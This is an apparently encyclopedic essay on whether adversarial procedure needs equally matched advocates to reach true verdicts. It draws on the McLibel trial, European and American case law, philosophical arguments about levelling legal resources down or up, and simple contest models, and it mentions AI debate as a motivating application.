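# Parity between opposing advocates as a condition of finding truth by argument

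## What parity between advocates means and why adversarial procedure assumes it

In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present the evidence and arguments, and a largely passive judge decides the dispute. English and American courts work this way, while in the inquisitorial tradition of much of continental Europe, the judge leads more of the inquiry. Some researchers have proposed supervising AI systems with an adversarial procedure called *AI debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable or less informed judge chooses between them. "Judge" here means whoever decides after hearing the advocates, including a jury or an AI model.

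People who defend this design as a way of finding truth expect it to make the better case win more often. This seems to depend on *parity*, meaning that the opposing advocates are roughly equal in skill, resources, access to evidence, and ability to produce and answer arguments. Real advocates are often far from equal in these respects.

### A mismatched trial

In September 1990 McDonald's sued Helen Steel and David Morris for libel over a six-page leaflet titled "What's wrong with McDonald's?". The leaflet accused the company of wrecking rainforest, selling unhealthy food, exploiting children through advertising, and mistreating animals and workers. Steel earned about £65 a week working part-time in a bar, and Morris was an unemployed single father. English law presumed a defamatory statement false, so Steel and Morris had to prove the leaflet true. The authorities refused them legal aid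 because the scheme excluded defamation.

So they defended themselves, for 313 court days between June 1994 and December 1996, in what was then the longest trial in English history. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), volunteer lawyers drafted their first pleadings, represented them at five pre-trial hearings and spoke for them on three occasions during the trial. They had no lawyer at any hearing on whether the leaflet was true. McDonald's had leading and junior counsel experienced in libel throughout, supported by one or two solicitors and other assistants.

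Steel and Morris mostly lost. The trial judge, Mr Justice Bell, rejected their claims about rainforest, starvation and food poisoning. But he agreed that McDonald's exploited children through its advertising, was responsible for cruelty in the rearing and slaughter of some of the animals it used, and had claimed a nutritional benefit its food did not have. The Court of Appeal accepted one more charge, about diet and heart disease, and cut the damages against Steel to £36,000 and against Morris to £40,000.

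Steel and Morris thought the mismatch produced a wrong result. They said that with money to trace and pay witnesses, they could have proved more of the leaflet, for instance on food safety or on hostility to trade unions. They may have been right, but they may also have failed to prove those charges because the charges were false. Nobody can check a libel verdict against a known right answer, so it is very hard to tell from any single case what effect unequal advocates had.

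### Two reasons to expect truth from partisans

The two classic arguments for letting partisans run an inquiry depend on the quality of the advocates in different ways.

One argument for adversarial procedure is that opposed biases cancel out. Each advocate selects, colours and exaggerates in a known direction, so a judge who hears both can settle somewhere between them. The historian Thomas Macaulay wrote in the nineteenth century that the fairest decision comes when two men argue as unfairly as possible on opposite sides, because then no important consideration will altogether escape notice.

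In a simple model where the judge splits the difference, the advocates' exaggerations cancel only if they are equally large. Suppose repairing a damaged van really costs £10,000. If the owner's advocate talks the figure up to £14,000 and the other driver's advocate talks it down to £6,000, the judge gets the right figure. If the other driver's advocate is feeble and only gets it down to £9,000, the midpoint becomes £11,500. In general, if one side pushes the estimate up by *a* and the other pushes it down by *b*, the midpoint is off by (*a* − *b*)/2. The error depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*, so in this model two equally clumsy advocates do as well as two equally brilliant ones.

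Judges do not literally split differences. A judge who knew *a* and *b* could correct for them without parity, but a passive judge hears only the finished arguments and rarely knows how much of a strong case comes from the facts and how much from the advocate.

The other answer is that two partisans who divide the labour, each searching one side, search harder than one neutral person can search both. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known statement of this argument with the lawyer John Randall in a 1958 report on professional responsibility. They imagined a judge who has to manage without advocates. The judge must build the strongest case for one party, which takes real sympathy with that party, then do the same for the other, and then view both cases with suspicion. Few people can do this. Fuller and Randall thought that a familiar pattern usually seems to emerge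 early, and the judge puts the matching label on the case. From then on, evidence that fits the label impresses the judge, who only half listens to evidence against it. Two advocates keep the question open for longer because each has a motive to resist the other's label.

Fuller (1978) argues in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* that the essence of adjudication lies in the affected party's chance to take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, rather than in the office of the judge. If the judge's office were the essence, it would hardly matter whether a litigant offered proofs, made an emotional appeal or invited the judge to throw dice. If Fuller is right, a party who cannot make use of the chance to take part has received something less than adjudication, however impartial the judge.

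The division-of-labour argument depends on how good each advocate's search is in absolute terms. If Steel and Morris never find the nutrition expert who could support them, McDonald's has no reason to find her for them, and the judge will not know that she exists. Equality itself seems to matter less, because once both sides have found everything worth finding, a tenth investigator on one side adds nothing. Fuller's point about early labels makes even this argument partly comparative, since a dominant advocate can supply the label and a weak opponent may fail to dislodge it. The political philosopher Shai Agmon has examined the two arguments in detail. Roughly, bias-cancelling depends on the gap between the advocates, while search depends mainly on how good the weaker one is.

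People also defend adversarial procedure for reasons other than finding truth. The American legal scholar Monroe Freedman describes the adversary system in the United States as a set of constitutional rights, including the effective assistance of counsel, trial by jury and the right to confront witnesses, and argues that an essential function of the system is to maintain a free society. A procedure could serve that function well and still be mediocre at finding facts.

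### What advocates can be unequal in

Advocates can be unequal in at least four ways: skill, money, access to evidence and volume of argument. The two sides in the McDonald's trial were unequal in all four. These inequalities tend to occur together, since money buys most of the other advantages, but they occur alone often enough to need separate treatment.

The defendants gave up most of an appeal because they lacked skill. During the trial they challenged, on seven grounds, the judge's reading of the leaflet's section on food and health. The day before the hearing they dropped six of the grounds, partly because they lacked time and legal advice, and because they mistakenly believed they could raise them again after the trial. An experienced lawyer would probably have prevented that error, but a bigger photocopying budget would not have.

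The difference in money was enormous. The British Government's own submission to the European Court of Human Rights mentioned an estimate of more than £10 million for the company's legal expenses. The defendants had raised about £40,000 in donations, which makes the ratio something like 250 to one. Small items hurt too. A transcript of each day's evidence cost about £750. McDonald's at first supplied free copies, then stopped in July 1995, when Steel and Morris would not promise to use them only for the trial. After that they bought cheaper transcripts about three weeks late, and said that this hampered their cross-examination. (The Court of Appeal was unconvinced. It saw no substantial evidence that the delay had harmed them.)

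Access to evidence is separate from an advocate's skill, because even an excellent barrister cannot argue from documents that the other side has withheld. Between October 1989, almost a year before it sued, and some time in 1991, McDonald's hired seven private investigators to infiltrate London Greenpeace, the small campaign group behind the leaflet. Before the trial, Steel and Morris asked for the investigators' notes, and the company replied that there were none. During the trial it emerged that the notes existed. In June 1996, almost two years into the trial, Mr Justice Bell ordered McDonald's to hand them over, minus the parts that did not bear on the investigators' evidence.

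The volume of material also matters. The trial involved about 40,000 pages of documents and 130 live witnesses, and the defendants, Steel and Morris, asked for adjournments several times because they were physically exhausted. But the volume did not all come from the richer side. Steel and Morris called 59 of the witnesses, and the Government argued that their evidence and submissions had taken up most of the court's time. *Flooding*, which means producing more claims or documents than the opponent or the judge can examine, requires the capacity to produce material, and how much money or skill that takes depends on the technology of the day.

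### Parity and sufficiency, accuracy and win rate

Parity is a relation between two advocates, while *sufficiency* means that an individual advocate has enough skill and resources to present the case adequately, whatever the other side has. Two confused people without lawyers have parity, but neither can present a case adequately. A competent solicitor has sufficiency even when facing the most expensive litigator in the country, though the two are not at parity.

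The distinction matters because the remedies differ. One can create parity by *levelling down*, or limiting what the better-resourced side may use. If an English court had forbidden McDonald's to hire leading counsel, the gap would have narrowed, but Steel and Morris still could not have paid an expert on diet and cancer. That would be progress on the bias-cancelling argument but not on the division-of-labour argument. On the latter it might even be a loss, since the court would get a worse search from McDonald's and no better a search from Steel and Morris.

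*Accuracy* is the share of disputes that the judge decides for the side that is right on the facts and the law. People easily confuse it with the win rate, which is much simpler to count, but claimants can win exactly as often as they are right even when accuracy is low. Suppose claimants are right in 60 of 100 disputes and win 60. The court might have ruled for all 40 claimants who were wrong and only 20 of those who were right, making its accuracy 20 per cent.

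Changes in win rates call for the same caution, because changing an outcome improves accuracy only if the old outcome was wrong. Suppose claimants deserve to win sixty of 100 cases, and better lawyers win them fifteen more than before. If they had been winning 45, all deserved, the new wins can raise accuracy from 85 per cent to 100. If they had been winning the sixty they deserved, the new wins lower it from 100 per cent to 85. Court studies that assign lawyers at random have found that better representation can change outcomes, but that finding alone doesn't show that accuracy improved.

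How far a mismatch between advocates can distort the result also depends on the *merit advantage*, meaning how much easier a case is to argue because it is correct. If the advantage is very large, a weak advocate with the correct case will beat a skilled one with the wrong case. If it is small, the result depends heavily on persuasive skill, the ability to win the judge's agreement whether or not the position is true. Neither Macaulay nor Fuller measured the size of the merit advantage.

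### Equality of arms in Europe

European human rights law has a doctrine called *equality of arms*, which sounds like a demand for parity. It derives from the right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights gave the standard formulation for civil disputes in *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993).

Dombo, a Dutch company, claimed that its bank had orally agreed to extend its credit. Only Dombo's managing director and the manager of the bank's local branch had been at the meeting. Dutch law at the time did not let a party testify in its own case. It treated the managing director as the company itself, so he could not testify, but it treated the branch manager as an employee, so he could. Dombo dismissed its director before the hearing, but the judge decided that the dismissal was a sham to let him testify, and refused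 to hear him. The branch manager testified, and Dombo lost.

The European Court held that each party must have a "reasonable opportunity" to present its case, including its evidence, under conditions that do not put it at a "substantial disadvantage" against its opponent. This formula combines the two ideas from the previous section, sufficiency and comparison. It requires that each party have a sufficient opportunity, and it allows one party to be at a disadvantage as long as the disadvantage is not substantial. The Court found that hearing only one of two people who had negotiated on an equal footing failed this test.

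Four of the nine judges disagreed. Judge Martens, joined in dissent by Judge Pettiti, worried that readers might take the wording to promise both parties "substantively equal chances of success". He thought equality of arms in civil cases could only be formal, meaning an equal opportunity to bring one's case, arguments and evidence before the court. He added that the Dutch courts had been free to discount the branch manager's testimony because he worked for the bank. In terms of the van example, Martens trusted the judge to know *a* and subtract it.

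The majority's view of Dombo's chances of success was not far from his. It refused Dombo's claim for compensation because the claim assumed that Dombo would have won if its director had testified. The director's evidence might have left the Dutch court with two contradictory statements and a need for other evidence to choose between them. The Court therefore found a breach without finding that the Dutch court had reached the wrong result. Other violations are also procedural. The examples in legalblog.ie's *Equality of Arms [ECHR]* include an appeal that nobody served on the other party and a time limit that stopped running for only one side.

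A lack of money is harder to fit into this pattern than a missing witness, because no rule of court had silenced Steel and Morris. They told the European Court of Human Rights that adversarial justice rests on "reasonable equality" between the parties. The Court did not go that far, holding that a state need not use public funds to secure total equality of arms and may choose its own means of making the hearing fair, such as by simplifying the procedure. Whether a fair hearing requires legal aid depends on what is at stake for the litigant, how complex the law and procedure are, and how well the litigant can manage alone.

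An earlier libel defendant, a journalist named McVicar, had lost on those criteria. He too had gone without legal aid, but he had one main allegation to prove, in a trial of just over two weeks, and a specialist solicitor had represented him before the trial and on appeal. Steel and Morris faced a much larger trial, with expert evidence on nutrition, disease and food safety, and some hundred days of legal argument. The Court accepted that they were articulate and resourceful, and that the English judges had tried hard to help them. Mr Justice Bell had rephrased their questions to witnesses and relaxed the usual formalities, and the Court of Appeal had done legal research to supplement theirs. The Court held that none of this was a substitute for sustained representation by an experienced lawyer who knew the case.

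That finding matters to anyone who hopes that an active judge can make up for a weak advocate, although the Court confined it to an "exceptionally demanding" case. The judges found the disparity in legal help so great that it was bound to cause unfairness in a case like this one, but they never said that a fairer trial would have ended differently. On the complaints about particular rulings, they observed that a lawyer might have softened the effect of those rulings even if the result had stayed the same.

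### The American minimum

The United States Supreme Court has addressed parity between advocates piece by piece, mostly in criminal cases. The foundational case is *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). Clarence Gideon, charged in Florida with breaking into a poolroom, asked for a lawyer, but the trial judge refused because Florida then appointed lawyers only in capital cases. Gideon defended himself, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer to a defendant who faces a serious charge and cannot afford one. Justice Black pointed out that governments pay lawyers to prosecute and defendants with money hire lawyers to defend them, so both evidently consider lawyers necessary. Gideon had a lawyer at his second trial, and the jury acquitted him.

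The right in *Gideon* is a right to a lawyer, but not to one with the prosecutor's budget, investigators or laboratory. *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) added a limited right to expert help. Glen Ake's only defence to a murder charge was insanity, and no psychiatrist had examined him about his state of mind at the time of the killings. The Court held that once a poor defendant shows that his sanity is likely to be a significant factor at trial, the state must give him access to a competent psychiatrist who will examine him and help prepare the defence. Justice Marshall's opinion added that the defendant may not choose the psychiatrist and that the state need not buy him everything a richer defendant could buy.

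Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a defence lawyer does not have to be very good. David Washington had pleaded guilty to three murders, and before he was sentenced his lawyer did not seek a psychiatric examination or call character witnesses. The Court upheld the death sentence. A defendant who complains of his lawyer must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and judges must start from a strong presumption that it did not. He must also show a reasonable probability that the outcome would have been different without the lawyer's errors. Judges applying this test do not compare the defence lawyer with the prosecutor.

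Marshall dissented, and his objection bears directly on the division-of-labour argument. When a bad lawyer fails to investigate, the evidence that would prove the harm may be missing from the record for that very reason. A court reviewing the file cannot easily tell whether a prosecution case that looks strong was strong or only unopposed. The European Court did not have to solve this problem, because it found breaches in *Dombo* and *Steel and Morris* without settling who should have won.

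In civil cases Americans have no general constitutional right to an appointed lawyer, even when they could be jailed. A South Carolina family court jailed Michael Turner for twelve months for contempt because he had fallen behind on child support. Neither he nor the child's mother had a lawyer at the short hearing. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the state did not automatically owe him one. Other safeguards could be enough: notice that his ability to pay was the critical question, a form asking about his finances, a chance to respond at the hearing, and an express finding by the judge that he could pay. The Court ruled for Turner because he had received none of these.

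Part of the Court's reasoning against giving a poor man a lawyer was a concern for parity. The parent seeking the money often has no lawyer either, and if the state supplied one only to the parent who owes it, the hearing could become less fair and the risk of wrongly depriving a family of support could increase. The Court expressly left open cases in which the debt is owed to the state, which usually has a lawyer.

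## Philosophical arguments over whether unequal advocates make courts less accurate

The European Court found the McDonald's trial unfair without saying that Steel and Morris should have won. Philosophers who write about unequal lawyers have usually gone further and claimed that the inequality makes courts decide more cases wrongly, and for more than thirty years hardly any of them disputed this.

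### Wertheimer's case for levelling down

Alan Wertheimer, an American political philosopher, gave the claim its best-known form in *The Equalization of Legal Resources* (1988). He assumed that the facts and existing law usually determine which party deserves to win a civil dispute before the court rules, and that the court's main job is to identify that party. He allowed that some hard cases have no unique right answer, and that the party who deserves to win in law may lack any deeper moral claim. Money buys better lawyers and better lawyers win more often, so a rich party can win partly because it is rich. Wertheimer thought it reasonable to suppose that equalising the two sides' resources would make just results more likely than leaving lawyers to the market.

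He did not object in principle to equalising by raising the poorer side, but he thought it too demanding and mainly defended levelling down. The limit on a party's spending would depend on what its opponent could spend. If a van owner with £3,000 to spend sues a haulage company, the company may also spend about £3,000, but when it fights another haulage company of the same size it may spend what it likes.

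Wertheimer exempted criminal defence. Criminal procedure deliberately favours the defendant, most obviously by making the prosecution prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. *Undercutting Justice* (Agmon, 2021) reports that Wertheimer inferred from this that defendants should be free to buy "the best legal representation that money can buy". When expensive lawyers free a guilty client, the court is less accurate but no innocent person goes to prison, so the exemption makes sense only if accuracy is not all that matters.

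### Agmon's two assumptions

Agmon thinks the usual defences of adversarial procedure work only if nobody can buy a better lawyer than the opponent has. He looks most closely at the argument that opposed biases cancel out, which he says assumes that each party presents the best argument available for its side (the qualitative assumption) and that the two arguments are about equally good (the comparative assumption). These assumptions are close to sufficiency and parity, and Agmon holds that a market in lawyers regularly makes both false.

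He considers three pairings of parties. He calls a party "poor" if it cannot pay for adequate representation in the case at hand, including experts and investigators as well as a lawyer.

When both parties are poor, neither has an advantage, but both argue badly. Agmon compares the result to a coin toss, which treats the parties equally but gives no reason to expect the right answer. In the earlier example of the damaged van, two equally clumsy advocates led the judge to exactly the right figure only because both started from the true cost of the repair and exaggerated by the same amount. If neither side can afford an engineer's report, their figures and the midpoint between them may have little to do with the true cost.

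When a rich party meets a poor one, the poor party's argument is weak and the rich party's dominates. Agmon also treats a case as rich against poor when both sides have enough but the gap between them is still wide enough to tilt the decision. When two rich parties meet, both assumptions hold.

He accepts that a better lawyer changes little where the evidence is ample and the law is clear. This limits his argument less than it might seem, because a rich party with a hopeless case can often settle it. The cases that go to trial are therefore more likely to be close ones, in which the quality of the lawyers can decide the outcome.

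A judge could try to help the weaker side, and some judges report doing so. Agmon replies that jurors lack the legal knowledge to repair a bad legal argument. Agmon also argues that a judge who builds one party's case takes over work that adversarial procedure assigns to the advocates, which revives Fuller's worry about one person playing every part. If judges have to step in, Agmon would rather let them lead the investigation openly than rely on vague compensation from a judge who is supposed to be passive.

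The reply about jurors is convincing for jury trials. The reply about mixing roles seems too quick, because the harm of mixing them has to be compared with the harm of leaving a weak case unrepaired. A family-court judge who asks a father like Michael Turner whether he can pay steps slightly outside the passive role, but probably makes a wrong finding less likely. Agmon's objection is stronger in a case like the McDonald's trial, where the missing work was months of preparation.

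### A floor and a limit

Levelling down would not by itself address the quality problem, so Agmon adds a floor. For each type of case, the state would set a minimum level of resources and pay for parties who cannot reach it. Above the floor, the richer party could use no more resources than the poorer party. Two rich parties could still spend freely against each other.

Equal spending is not always fair, because one side's case may cost more to prove. In such disputes, Agmon would set the threshold by the needs of the party with the more expensive case, or use a range instead of a single figure. He also asks only for an equal *opportunity*, since no budget rule can eliminate differences in lawyers' talent or the mistakes they make.

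A common objection to levelling down is that it takes something from one person and gives nothing to anyone. Blinding a sighted person, for example, doesn't improve anyone else's sight. Agmon replies that litigation is different, since one side's advantage is the other side's disadvantage. Limiting the rich party's lawyers improves the poor party's chance of winning, and because of the floor, the rich party can't complain that the limit left it with inadequate help.

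This answers the charge of pointlessness, but it concerns the poor party's *chance of winning*. A conclusion about accuracy also requires the premise that the chances the poor party gains are mostly in cases it deserves to win.

Another objection is that people who care more about a case should be allowed to spend more on it. Agmon imagines two women facing identical charges of theft. One is rich, dreads prison and spends everything she has on her defence. The other is poor, belongs to a minority group, believes the system is rigged and spends nothing. If the court treats them differently, it is hard to see why the rich woman's stronger feelings would justify the difference. Agmon adds that most people can spend only what they have, so legal spending is a poor measure of how much they care.

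The objection about pointlessness does trouble him when two rich parties sue each other, since their spending harms no poor opponent. His one reason for limiting it is that well-funded lawyers can drag out a case and use up court time that others need, but he leaves the question open. He says he can tolerate the difference between these lavish trials and trials between two adequately funded parties because judges should be able to work out the truth from fairly strong arguments on both sides.

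If adequate argument on both sides is enough for a judge to find the truth, the floor may provide most of the proposal's gain in accuracy. The limit on spending is worth having only if an excellent lawyer facing an adequate one misleads the judge noticeably more than two adequate lawyers do. Agmon believes this happens when the gap is wide, but he doesn't estimate how wide it must be.

He leaves the practical problems to others, including how to set the floors, pay for them, and stop rich parties from escaping into private arbitration. If adversarial courts turned out to need a market in lawyers to survive, he would conclude that the standard defence of those courts fails, though we might still keep them for lack of anything better.

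### Criminal defence and the supply of lawyers

Agmon rejects Wertheimer's exemption for criminal defendants. The standard of proof already protects defendants, and Agmon argues that also letting rich defendants spend without limit could favor them so much that trials no longer produce just results. If defendants need unlimited spending to be safe, then poor defendants need it too, and no state could pay for that.

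Most defendants have less money than the prosecution. Agmon thinks that in practice prosecutors fight to win, even though they are supposed to seek justice and need not press every advantage. Sometimes this is because their superiors judge them by how many people they imprison, and sometimes because they are convinced the defendant is guilty. Restraint might make the gap in money matter less than it does between civil parties, but a restrained prosecutor with better investigators will still present the better argument. And if a defendant's safety depends on the prosecutor's restraint, the contest between the two sides is no longer what protects the defendant.

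In *Equal Justice*, Wilmot-Smith (2019) gives a different reason for worrying about rich defendants. He is answering the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued that a just criminal system must give poor defendants adequate lawyers, but not necessarily lawyers as good as those rich defendants have. When one person sues another, one of them has to lose, but two people the state prosecutes separately can both be acquitted, so one defendant's brilliant barrister does not seem to harm the other defendant.

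Wilmot-Smith replies that this argument treats each case in isolation. A rule that lets rich people hire privately also affects which lawyers remain for everyone else. If the best lawyers take better-paid private work, poor defendants get worse lawyers than they would have had under a public system, and more of them are wrongly convicted. He compares a wholly public system with an unregulated market in which nobody gets state help, and says the worst-off would almost certainly prefer the public one.

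Scanlon assumed that poor defendants already have adequate lawyers, so he was not defending an unregulated market. To refute him, Wilmot-Smith needs to show that the private market makes adequate public defence impossible, or much harder to provide. That may be true where public pay is low, but it depends on facts about lawyers' careers that the philosophical argument cannot establish.

For courts in general, Wilmot-Smith argues from the rule of law, which requires officials to apply the law as it is. Judges need help to work out what the law requires. If they hear only one side, or only one side argued well, they get a skewed impression of the law and are more likely to decide wrongly. This extends the point about biases from evidence to law. A mistake about the law can also affect more cases than a mistake about who drove into the van, since later courts may follow it.

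His remedy goes well beyond Agmon's. Everyone in similar circumstances would have the same legal resources, and nobody could pay privately for more. Gilles and Friedman, in *Examining the Case for Socialized Law*, a 2020 review of his book, doubt that this would help the people he has in mind. Poor people in court often face the state, a landlord's management company, a debt collector or an insurer. In the reviewers' experience, these opponents send ordinary lawyers, whose quality a national equalisation scheme would barely change. The opponents win because the poor party usually has no lawyer at all and because they appear in the same courts again and again, and they would keep both advantages even if billionaires could no longer hire star litigators.

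If the reviewers are right about who faces whom, levelling down addresses a fairly rare kind of case, such as the McDonald's trial. Much more often, a tenant without a lawyer faces a tired housing lawyer, and her problem is a lack of sufficient legal help.

### Ebrahimi Afrouzi's arithmetic

All these arguments assume that when money helps the rich win more cases, at least a large share of the extra wins are undeserved. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) attacks that assumption with a simple example in *Leveling Down Legal Resources*.

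Suppose a court hears 100 civil cases, each between a rich party and a poor one, and each side deserves to win 50. With equal resources, the court decides 80 cases correctly, and each side wins 40 cases it deserves to win and ten it doesn't. If unequal resources then raise the rich side's wins from 50 to 60, the effect on accuracy depends on which ten cases now go to the rich side.

| The rich side's ten extra wins | Rich side's wins (deserved + undeserved) | Poor side's wins (deserved + undeserved) | Accuracy |
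|---|---|---|---|
| None, because resources are equal | 40 + 10 | 40 + 10 | 80% |
| All ten are undeserved | 40 + 20 | 30 + 10 | 70% |
| All ten correct errors | 50 + 10 | 40 + 0 | 90% |
| One corrects an error, nine are undeserved | 41 + 19 | 31 + 9 | 72% |
| Nine correct errors, one is undeserved | 49 + 11 | 39 + 1 | 88% |

If *x* of the ten extra wins correct errors, the other 10 − *x* create new ones, so accuracy in per cent is 80 + *x* − (10 − *x*), or 70 + 2*x*. Inequality therefore makes this court more accurate whenever more than five of the ten wins correct errors. Levelling down would then reduce accuracy to 80 per cent, from 90 if *x* is 10 or from 88 if *x* is 9.

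Ebrahimi Afrouzi applies the same example to criminal trials. Rich defendants win 60 per cent of their cases against the state, while poor defendants still win 50 per cent. Accuracy in rich defendants' trials takes the same four values. Accuracy across all trials changes half as much, to between 75 and 85 per cent, because his figures weight rich and poor defendants equally. Counting errors this way treats a wrongful acquittal as being as bad as a wrongful conviction, an equivalence Wertheimer rejects in exempting criminal defence.

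So even if the rich win more often, it doesn't follow that the courts make more mistakes. This is still true when the parties compete, so that my spending lowers your chances as well as raising mine, because the cases you lose as a result may be ones you deserved to lose.

Inequality can correct at most ten errors, because at parity the court makes only ten against the rich. If the rich side won 75 of the 100 cases while deserving 50, at least 25 of its wins would be undeserved, and accuracy could not be above 75 per cent. A very lopsided win rate can therefore prove that a court is inaccurate, but only if we know how many cases each side deserved to win, and usually we don't. A bank that sues only over clear debts may win 95 cases in 100 and deserve every win.

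The arithmetic doesn't show that inequality is harmless. Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows that a free market in lawyers may be "wholly unjustifiable" on other grounds, and his own figures provide one. At parity, ten errors go against the rich and ten against the poor. In the court that is 88 per cent accurate, one error goes against the rich and eleven against the poor. That court makes fewer errors in total, but the poor unjustly lose more cases than they do at parity.

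The example also fits Wertheimer's proposal better than Agmon's. Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives the levelled-down court an accuracy of 80 per cent, however low the common level is. Agmon would say that if the common level is very low, the court approaches a coin toss, so levelling down without a floor could do even worse than the example suggests. With a floor, the poor side's case improves while the rich side's shrinks, and the reformed court's accuracy might be 85 or 95 per cent, but we can't tell which from the example.

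### Does money mostly correct errors?

Showing that inequality between advocates *could* improve accuracy refutes the claim that it must reduce accuracy, but Wertheimer, in the words Ebrahimi Afrouzi quotes, said only that it was reasonable to suppose that equalising would help. The remaining disagreement is over whether inequality is more likely to improve accuracy or reduce it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's intuition, which he admits evidence could overturn, is that what the rich spend on lawyers does more to prevent wrong decisions against them than to trick courts into wrong decisions in their favour.

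The example depends on a strong form of this intuition. At parity the rich side loses 50 cases, 40 of them deservedly. If money reversed ten of those losses at random, only two of the reversals would correct errors, and accuracy would fall to 74 per cent. For accuracy to rise, money must be more than four times as likely to reverse an unjust loss as a deserved one. The 88 per cent result requires it to be 36 times as likely, reversing nine of the ten unjust losses and just one of the 40 deserved ones.

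More generally, if each side deserves to win half the cases and the court at parity has accuracy *A*, with errors falling equally on both sides, inequality improves accuracy only when this ratio is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*). The ratio must exceed 1.5 for a court that is right 60 per cent of the time, and 19 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. The threshold rises because a more accurate court makes fewer errors that the rich party's money could correct and more correct decisions that it could spoil.

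The ratio is closely related to the merit advantage, and a large ratio is not absurd, because a party who is in the right can spend money to find a document that exists or a witness who saw the crash, while a party in the wrong may find nothing helpful to buy. But this is a claim about how evidence works, and it could hold in disputes over a missing receipt but not in disputes over what a reasonable surgeon would have done.

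Ebrahimi Afrouzi supports his intuition by pointing out that fabricating evidence and bribing judges are illegal, so it would be odd to count them as things legal spending buys. This argument leaves out most of the ways a lawyer can lawfully mislead a court. A good cross-examiner can make an honest witness sound unsure. A party that consults five experts can call the one who agrees with it. Delay can wear down an opponent who is in the right until she accepts a bad settlement.

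He also says that a better defence lowers a party's chance of losing unjustly without raising its chance of winning unjustly, unless the opponent fails to put up a good enough case. This exception is what worried the other philosophers. A poor party without a lawyer, or without the expert the case depends on, will often fail to put up a good enough case, and a rich party with a bad case can then win because nobody exposes its weakness.

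The two old arguments for adversarial procedure suggest why intuitions differ here. Wertheimer is right if extra money mainly buys exaggeration, because spending more on one side then pulls the judge away from a balanced view, as in the van example. Ebrahimi Afrouzi may be right if the money mainly buys a better search, because the judge then learns true things that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Even then, each side shows the judge only the findings that help it, so a better search by one side can produce a lot of true but one-sided evidence. Economists have modeled when each of his possibilities holds.

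Nobody seems to have published a reply to Ebrahimi Afrouzi. He puts the burden of proof on people who want to level down, which is fair because they propose to restrict what others may spend. But that doesn't make his intuition any better supported than theirs.

### Levelling up

Levelling up means creating parity by giving the weaker side more. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's arithmetic formally applies to it too, since a poor party's extra wins can also be undeserved. In his example of a court that is 90 per cent accurate, all ten errors go against the poor. Accuracy rises to 100 per cent if better lawyers for the poor correct those errors, but falls to 80 per cent if they instead win ten cases the poor should have lost.

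His intuition, however, supports levelling up. If legal spending mostly prevents unjust losses, funding more of it for the side that suffers most of them should make the court more accurate. He says that when the poor lose unjustly to the rich, it is because they lack sufficient resources, not because the rich have more than enough. He also objects much less to Wilmot-Smith than to the other two, because Wilmot-Smith treats levelling up as a serious option.

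Wertheimer and Agmon set aside more public funding for the weaker side because of its cost. Gilles and Friedman think reformers give up on it too early. When they wrote, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, had a budget of a little over $400 million. They would want to know what $4 billion or $40 billion could achieve before anyone abolished the private market for lawyers. Similarly, when rich defendants outspend a local prosecutor, they would give the prosecutor more money.

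In criminal cases, a legislature could tie funding for defence lawyers to what the government spends on prosecutors. *Resource Parity for Defense Counsel and the Struggle Between Public Choice* considers such a link and concludes that courts acting alone will probably not bring it about. The state pays for both sides in many of these cases, so it can compare and control the two budgets. It could also satisfy such a rule by levelling down, that is, by cutting the prosecutors' budget.

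Civil cases are harder, because the state doesn't control what a private party spends. If the state matched McDonald's spending on a libel action, McDonald's could spend more. Raising the poorer side to full parity therefore has no fixed cost unless the law also limits the richer side's spending. Sufficiency can have a fixed cost, because a competent solicitor and a nutrition expert for Steel and Morris would have cost the same however many barristers McDonald's hired, at least until McDonald's produced so much material that answering it required more people.

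## Economic models of a contest between unequal advocates

Ebrahimi Afrouzi and his opponents disagree about whether a richer party's money mostly reverses losses that party did not deserve. Economists have modeled this question, and their answers depend heavily on what the judge can do. In *contest models*, the judge responds mechanically to each side's effort. In *disclosure models*, the advocates can usually hide evidence but not forge it, and a clever judge can draw conclusions from what they leave out.

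### A lawsuit as a contest

The economist Gordon Tullock used simple formulas to study people who spend money competing for political favours, and other economists later applied them to lawsuits. In one simple version, the side that is right wins with probability

*mx* / (*mx* + *y*)

where *x* is the effort of the side that is right, *y* is the effort of the side that is wrong, and *m* is the merit advantage. Effort means anything that persuades, such as hours of legal work or expert witnesses. If *m* is 4, an hour spent on the correct case counts for as much as four hours spent on the incorrect one. If *m* is 1, being right doesn't help at all, and equal advocates produce a coin toss.

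The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any published study. Let *m* be 4. With equal effort, the side that is right wins 4/5 of the time, so accuracy is 80 per cent. Now let one side put in four times as much effort as the other. When that side is right, it wins 16/17 of the time, or 94 per cent. When it is wrong, the other side wins only 4/8 of the time, or 50 per cent. If each side is equally likely to be right, average accuracy is 72 per cent, eight points lower than with equal effort.

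The richer side's extra effort corrects some mistakes but creates more. In 100 such cases at parity, the richer side would lose ten unjustly and 40 deservedly. Its extra effort reverses about seven of the unjust losses and 15 of the deserved ones, so it is about 1.9 times as likely to reverse an unjust loss as a deserved one. For a court that is 80 per cent accurate at parity, that ratio has to exceed 4 before inequality helps, because deserved losses are four times as common as unjust ones.

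More generally, if the richer side puts in *r* times as much effort, the ratio is *m*(*m* + *r*)/(*mr* + 1), and it must exceed *m* for inequality to help. It is always below *m* when *m* and *r* are both above 1, so in this contest inequality always makes the court less accurate if the richer side is right half the time.

How much less accurate depends on the merit advantage.

| Richer side's effort compared with poorer side's | Accuracy if *m* = 1.5 | Accuracy if *m* = 4 | Accuracy if *m* = 20 |
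|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Twice as much | 59% | 78% | 94% |
| Four times as much | 56% | 72% | 91% |
| Ten times as much | 53% | 63% | 83% |

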